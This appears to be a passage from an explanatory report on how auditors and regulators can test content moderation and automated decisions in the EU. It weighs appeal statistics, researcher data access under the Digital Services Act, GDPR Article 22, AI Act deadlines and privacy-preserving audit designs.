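| Maynard, second half of 2025 | 45.3 million appeals to very large platforms | 39% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | All 10,285 decisions | 88% |
| The same | 2,907 decisions after seeing the content | 59% |
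| The same | Nearly 600 removed posts, content seen | 52% |
| The same | Fewer than 150 suspended accounts, content seen | 35% |

The first row comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard added up the platforms' own reports, which use different definitions of a complaint. YouTube reversed 9.6% of its decisions and the clothing marketplace SHEIN 93.5%. SHEIN probably isn't wrong nearly every time it removes a listing, and sellers may be winning after they supply a missing document. The 39% excludes another 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which published no outcomes.

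The other rows come from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The Centre is an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, but its decisions don't bind the platforms. In 7,378 cases, the Centre decided for the user by default because the platform didn't supply the content, so those decisions don't show that the sanction was wrong. The 59% isn't a rate of wrongful sanctions either, because most of the cases the Centre could examine were complaints that a platform had left harmful posts up. A platform that lost one of those cases had been too lenient.

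The 35% figure for suspended accounts is the most relevant to wrongful bans but the least reliable. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspensions, but the platforms supplied the content in under 3% of them. If the platforms were more willing to supply it when they expected to win, 35% is too low. The Centre also doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, two of the most common subjects in the complaints the Oversight Board received.

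Missing evidence may also explain another of Maynard's figures. Out-of-court bodies ruled against very large platforms in 85.5% of 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025. Maynard suggests that only strong cases get that far or that platforms judge themselves too kindly, but rulings made by default when evidence is missing could produce the same result. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report a similar pattern at User Rights, a German body where two of them work. User Rights found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified, but 66% of its rulings on restricted content rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user.

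Users who win a dispute don't always get a remedy. By User Rights' count, TikTok handled the disputed content as the body recommended in almost 90% of cases, while Meta did so in about 13%.

An auditor can still use appeals to find that one rule causes far more trouble than another, and an innocent person who wins an appeal gets the post or account back. But an auditor can't calculate a false positive rate or a targeting slope from appeals, or from complaints about bans.

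### Who can obtain data from platforms

A user can see only their own case. Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to tell the user what it restricted, which rule it applied, whether it used automation, and how to appeal. Platforms also send these explanations, without personal data, to a public database. The database contains no comparable cases that the platform left alone, so nobody can calculate a slope from it.

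Very large platforms must also undergo an outside audit each year. The auditors work with the company's internal records, so they are well placed to run the tests described here, but the Act doesn't prescribe them. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, explain that the reports measure companies against the risks named in the Act and don't address whether users are safe. Auditors sometimes contradict the company that hired them. FTI Consulting, for example, rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

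Independent researchers can request internal data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act if they are studying a systemic risk. These risks include threats to free expression, so a study of retaliation against critics should qualify. The European Commission (2025) lists conditions even for access to public data, including independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding and the ability to keep personal data secure.

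Researchers have been able to apply for internal data since 28 October 2025, but the process has been slow. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) is one team's account of applying for TikTok data that day. The Irish regulator told the team on 19 February that its application failed on five of seven points, including proof of independence and data security. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that a Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access.

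The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok put up barriers that left researchers with partial or unreliable public data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. It also provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram don't give users an effective way to challenge moderation decisions.

The duties on audits and internal data apply only to services that the Commission has designated as very large. In August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, designating ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The duties do not cover a small forum or a benefits agency.

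### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers agencies and shops as well as platforms. Under Article 15, people can obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The CJEU applied Article 22 to SCHUFA's credit scores.

Whether Article 22 covers moderation is disputed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, published draft guidelines in 2025. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the Board took the view in the draft that the article may cover suspending an account or removing content if no person takes part in the decision. Meta objected that routine moderation lacks the serious effects that the article requires. This argument is reasonable for a single removed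 post but much weaker for a permanent ban on an account that provides someone's living. The Board adopted the final version, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), in September. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which will have to decide which moderation decisions the article covers.

The GDPR gives individuals rights over their own cases, whereas an auditor needs thousands of cases. Campaigners can ask many people to request their files, then pool the results, but the volunteers are a self-selected sample, like people who appeal.

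### The AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act will require more of this testing. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including face recognition that identifies people at a distance and systems that help public authorities grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Providers of these systems will have to check their data for bias, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for such uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

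Systems already on the market by then will be exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A shop could keep using an older face-recognition system for years without meeting these duties. Content moderation isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Robodebt's averaging would probably fall outside the Act, because the Act doesn't cover software that only carries out fixed rules written by people.

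Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the right applies even if a person made the final decision, so it covers cases that the GDPR's rule on automated decisions may miss. The 2026 amendments kept the right's starting date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the section that defines high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

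Regulators have gained some powers sooner. The European Commission's AI Office now supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Office order a company to give access to its systems, keep its records and admit outside experts. The Office can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which places few duties on moderation software.

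### Privacy

Operators often refuse to share records on the grounds that they contain personal data. The concern is legitimate, particularly in a test for retaliation, because a file linking people's complaints, political posts and penalties would be very useful to anyone who wanted to punish critics.

Since July 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed providers and users of most AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias in their systems. They must first consider whether other data, including artificial data, would be enough. The article doesn't require these checks for systems outside the high-risk category.

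The same article forbids giving other parties access to the sensitive data, so it is much more useful to an operator than to an independent auditor. The auditor could instead write the analysis and have the operator run it on its own computers, releasing only totals and slopes. Small groups would need merging so that nobody could identify a person from the results. The auditor would still have to trust that the operator had supplied every record, including those of people whose accounts it had sanctioned and later deleted. A regulator could check this by compiling its own list of known sanctions, for example from users' appeals, and confirming that each one appears in the data.
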